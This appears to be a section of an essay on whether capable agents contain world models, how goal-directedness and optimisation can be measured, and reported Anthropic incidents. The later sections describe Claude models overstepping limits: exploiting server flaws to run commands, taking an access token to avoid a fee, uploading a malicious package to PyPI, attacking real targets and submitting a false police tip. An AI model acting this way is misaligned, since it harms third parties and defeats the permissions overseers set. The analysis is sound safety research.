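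Systems that can pursue many goals must contain a good deal of information about the world. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that a system which adapts well enough to a large set of changes in its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment, which describes which variables affect which others. Their proof covers single decisions that do not influence the rest of the environment.

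*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to tasks with many steps. "World model" has several meanings (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026), but in this theorem it means a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

The theorem concerns agents that receive a goal as part of their input. A goal may be a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For every such goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. The environment must have fixed rules and a finite number of states, all reachable from one another. The agent must observe the environment fully and must not choose its actions at random.

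An experimenter can find out what such an agent's policy implies about the world by offering it a choice between two goals. Suppose we want to know how often a lever opens a door. We could ask the agent to make the door open either at most 20 times in 100 pulls or more than 20 times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. We then repeat the question with other thresholds. If the lever works 30% of the time, a good agent will switch goals at a threshold of around 30, which reveals the probability.

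If P is the true probability of a result, the error in the estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5, n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the limit is 0.105. Extending the goals to 201 steps halves it to 0.053. For a rare event with P = 0.01, the limit with 51 steps is 0.021, about twice the probability. The agent may therefore have almost no information about rare events, including accidents that matter for safety.

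Richens and colleagues also proved that the result fails for agents that consider only the immediate effects of their next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its policy puts no useful limits on the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the original theorem to agents that cannot observe everything, agents whose choices are partly random, and agents that can achieve fewer goals.

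These theorems show that a capable agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct a world model. They don't show that the agent stores the model in a separate part or consults it when it acts. A lookup table with the right action for every goal and history would satisfy the 2025 theorem without comparing any plans. To judge whether a system searches, we still need evidence from inside it, such as the results of the experiments on Sokoban networks.

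The experimenter also has to know the agent's goal. If a driver turns away from the airport, we can't tell whether the driver wants to go somewhere else or has a bad map. We would need to know either the goal or the map to learn about the other from the turn. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* cites a related proof by Bellot and colleagues that differences between an agent's internal model and its environment strictly limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour.

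### Models that work around restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) gives a practical test for these definitions. It describes Claude models that exploited software flaws, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around a tool's limits. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour "persistence". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes the company explaining that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

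Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university-hosted online tool it needed. The model found a script on the server that returned any file requested, used the script to read its own code, and exploited a flaw in that code to run commands on the server. The article also describes how Claude Mythos 5 took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database without paying the fee.

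Anthropic says the cases had minimal effects, but a useful measure should still flag them. To flag them by looking for internal search, an inspector would have needed to see whether the model considered both stopping and the workaround, and what determined its choice. The model's written reasoning might contain some of this evidence.

To reach a verdict under Flint's definition, a tester would have needed to run the same task with and without the restriction. A model that finishes both times is robust, but the tester would also have needed to check how it finished.

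Optimisation power would have required a suitable baseline. Compared with random commands, any completed task is extremely improbable, so the score is high whether or not the model broke a rule. A better baseline would be a version of the model that stops at every restriction. That version never succeeds on a task with no permitted solution, so a single success by the model scores infinitely many bits.

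Definitions based on prediction need to be tested in situations where "finish the task" and "finish the task within the rules" lead to different actions. Even then, the choice of score matters. In September 2026, Anthropic tested its models on a simulated hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models roughly 30% of the time. If we simplify this to a choice between taking the action and not taking it, MEG gives 0.28 bits for 80% and 0.12 bits for 30%. But it would give 0 bits for a model that took the action half the time, because choosing at random would produce the same rate, so a safety report should include the rate itself.

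Definitions by adaptation would have needed tests in which someone changed the consequences and told the model. Anthropic did something close to this when it investigated earlier and more serious incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

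Anthropic's researchers restarted the models partway through these incidents and edited the evidence they saw. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. When the researchers made it clearer that this was false, the model acknowledged more risk of real harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which had attacked a company that it recognised as real, responded more readily and went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised.

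The original records could not have shown this difference, since both models had attacked real targets. The edited runs suggest that telling Opus 4.7 more clearly what it may do might work as a safeguard, but that this would probably not be enough for Mythos 5. The newer models may behave differently on real systems, however, because in the test they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

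### Harm without search, and search without harm

One objection to using any of these definitions for safety is that a system can do great harm without searching. A heuristic that approves every loan or gives every patient the same dose could hurt many people. A lookup table can also reproduce the errors of an earlier search. In the eight-outcome example, a table filled in by running full search with the faulty evaluator would lead to the worst outcome in every arrangement without comparing anything.

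Harm does not require a harmful objective either. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models in Anthropic's October report, was assigned to make up and perform example tasks on random web pages. On a police site about unsolved murders, it submitted an invented tip. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone. The police site marked the tip as spam, but the incident would have been just as unintended if officers had acted on it. Testing the model for a goal of deceiving the police might have found none.

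The objection shows that a verdict of "no search" is not evidence of safety, but the verdict can still help predict the kind of failure. A fixed heuristic tends to repeat its mistakes, so developers who find one mistake can look for similar cases. But if the system searches, it may find a new workaround each time they block the last one.

A strong optimiser can also be harmless. Stockfish plays chess far better than any person, and giving it a thousand times as much computing power would only make it better at chess. It can only choose legal moves, and its simulator contains only the board. We can therefore infer very little about danger from a high score for optimisation power in chess.

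But giving a system a narrow task does not confine it in this way. Anthropic found no sign in the incidents it investigated that the models pursued any goal beyond the assigned exercise, and in some cases they tried to stop. In each exercise, the models only had to obtain a piece of secret information from one fictional target. They did damage because they could take many kinds of action and had a great deal of knowledge about the systems they could reach. To judge whether a strong optimiser is safely confined, we need to know what it can do and predict, as well as what task it has been given.
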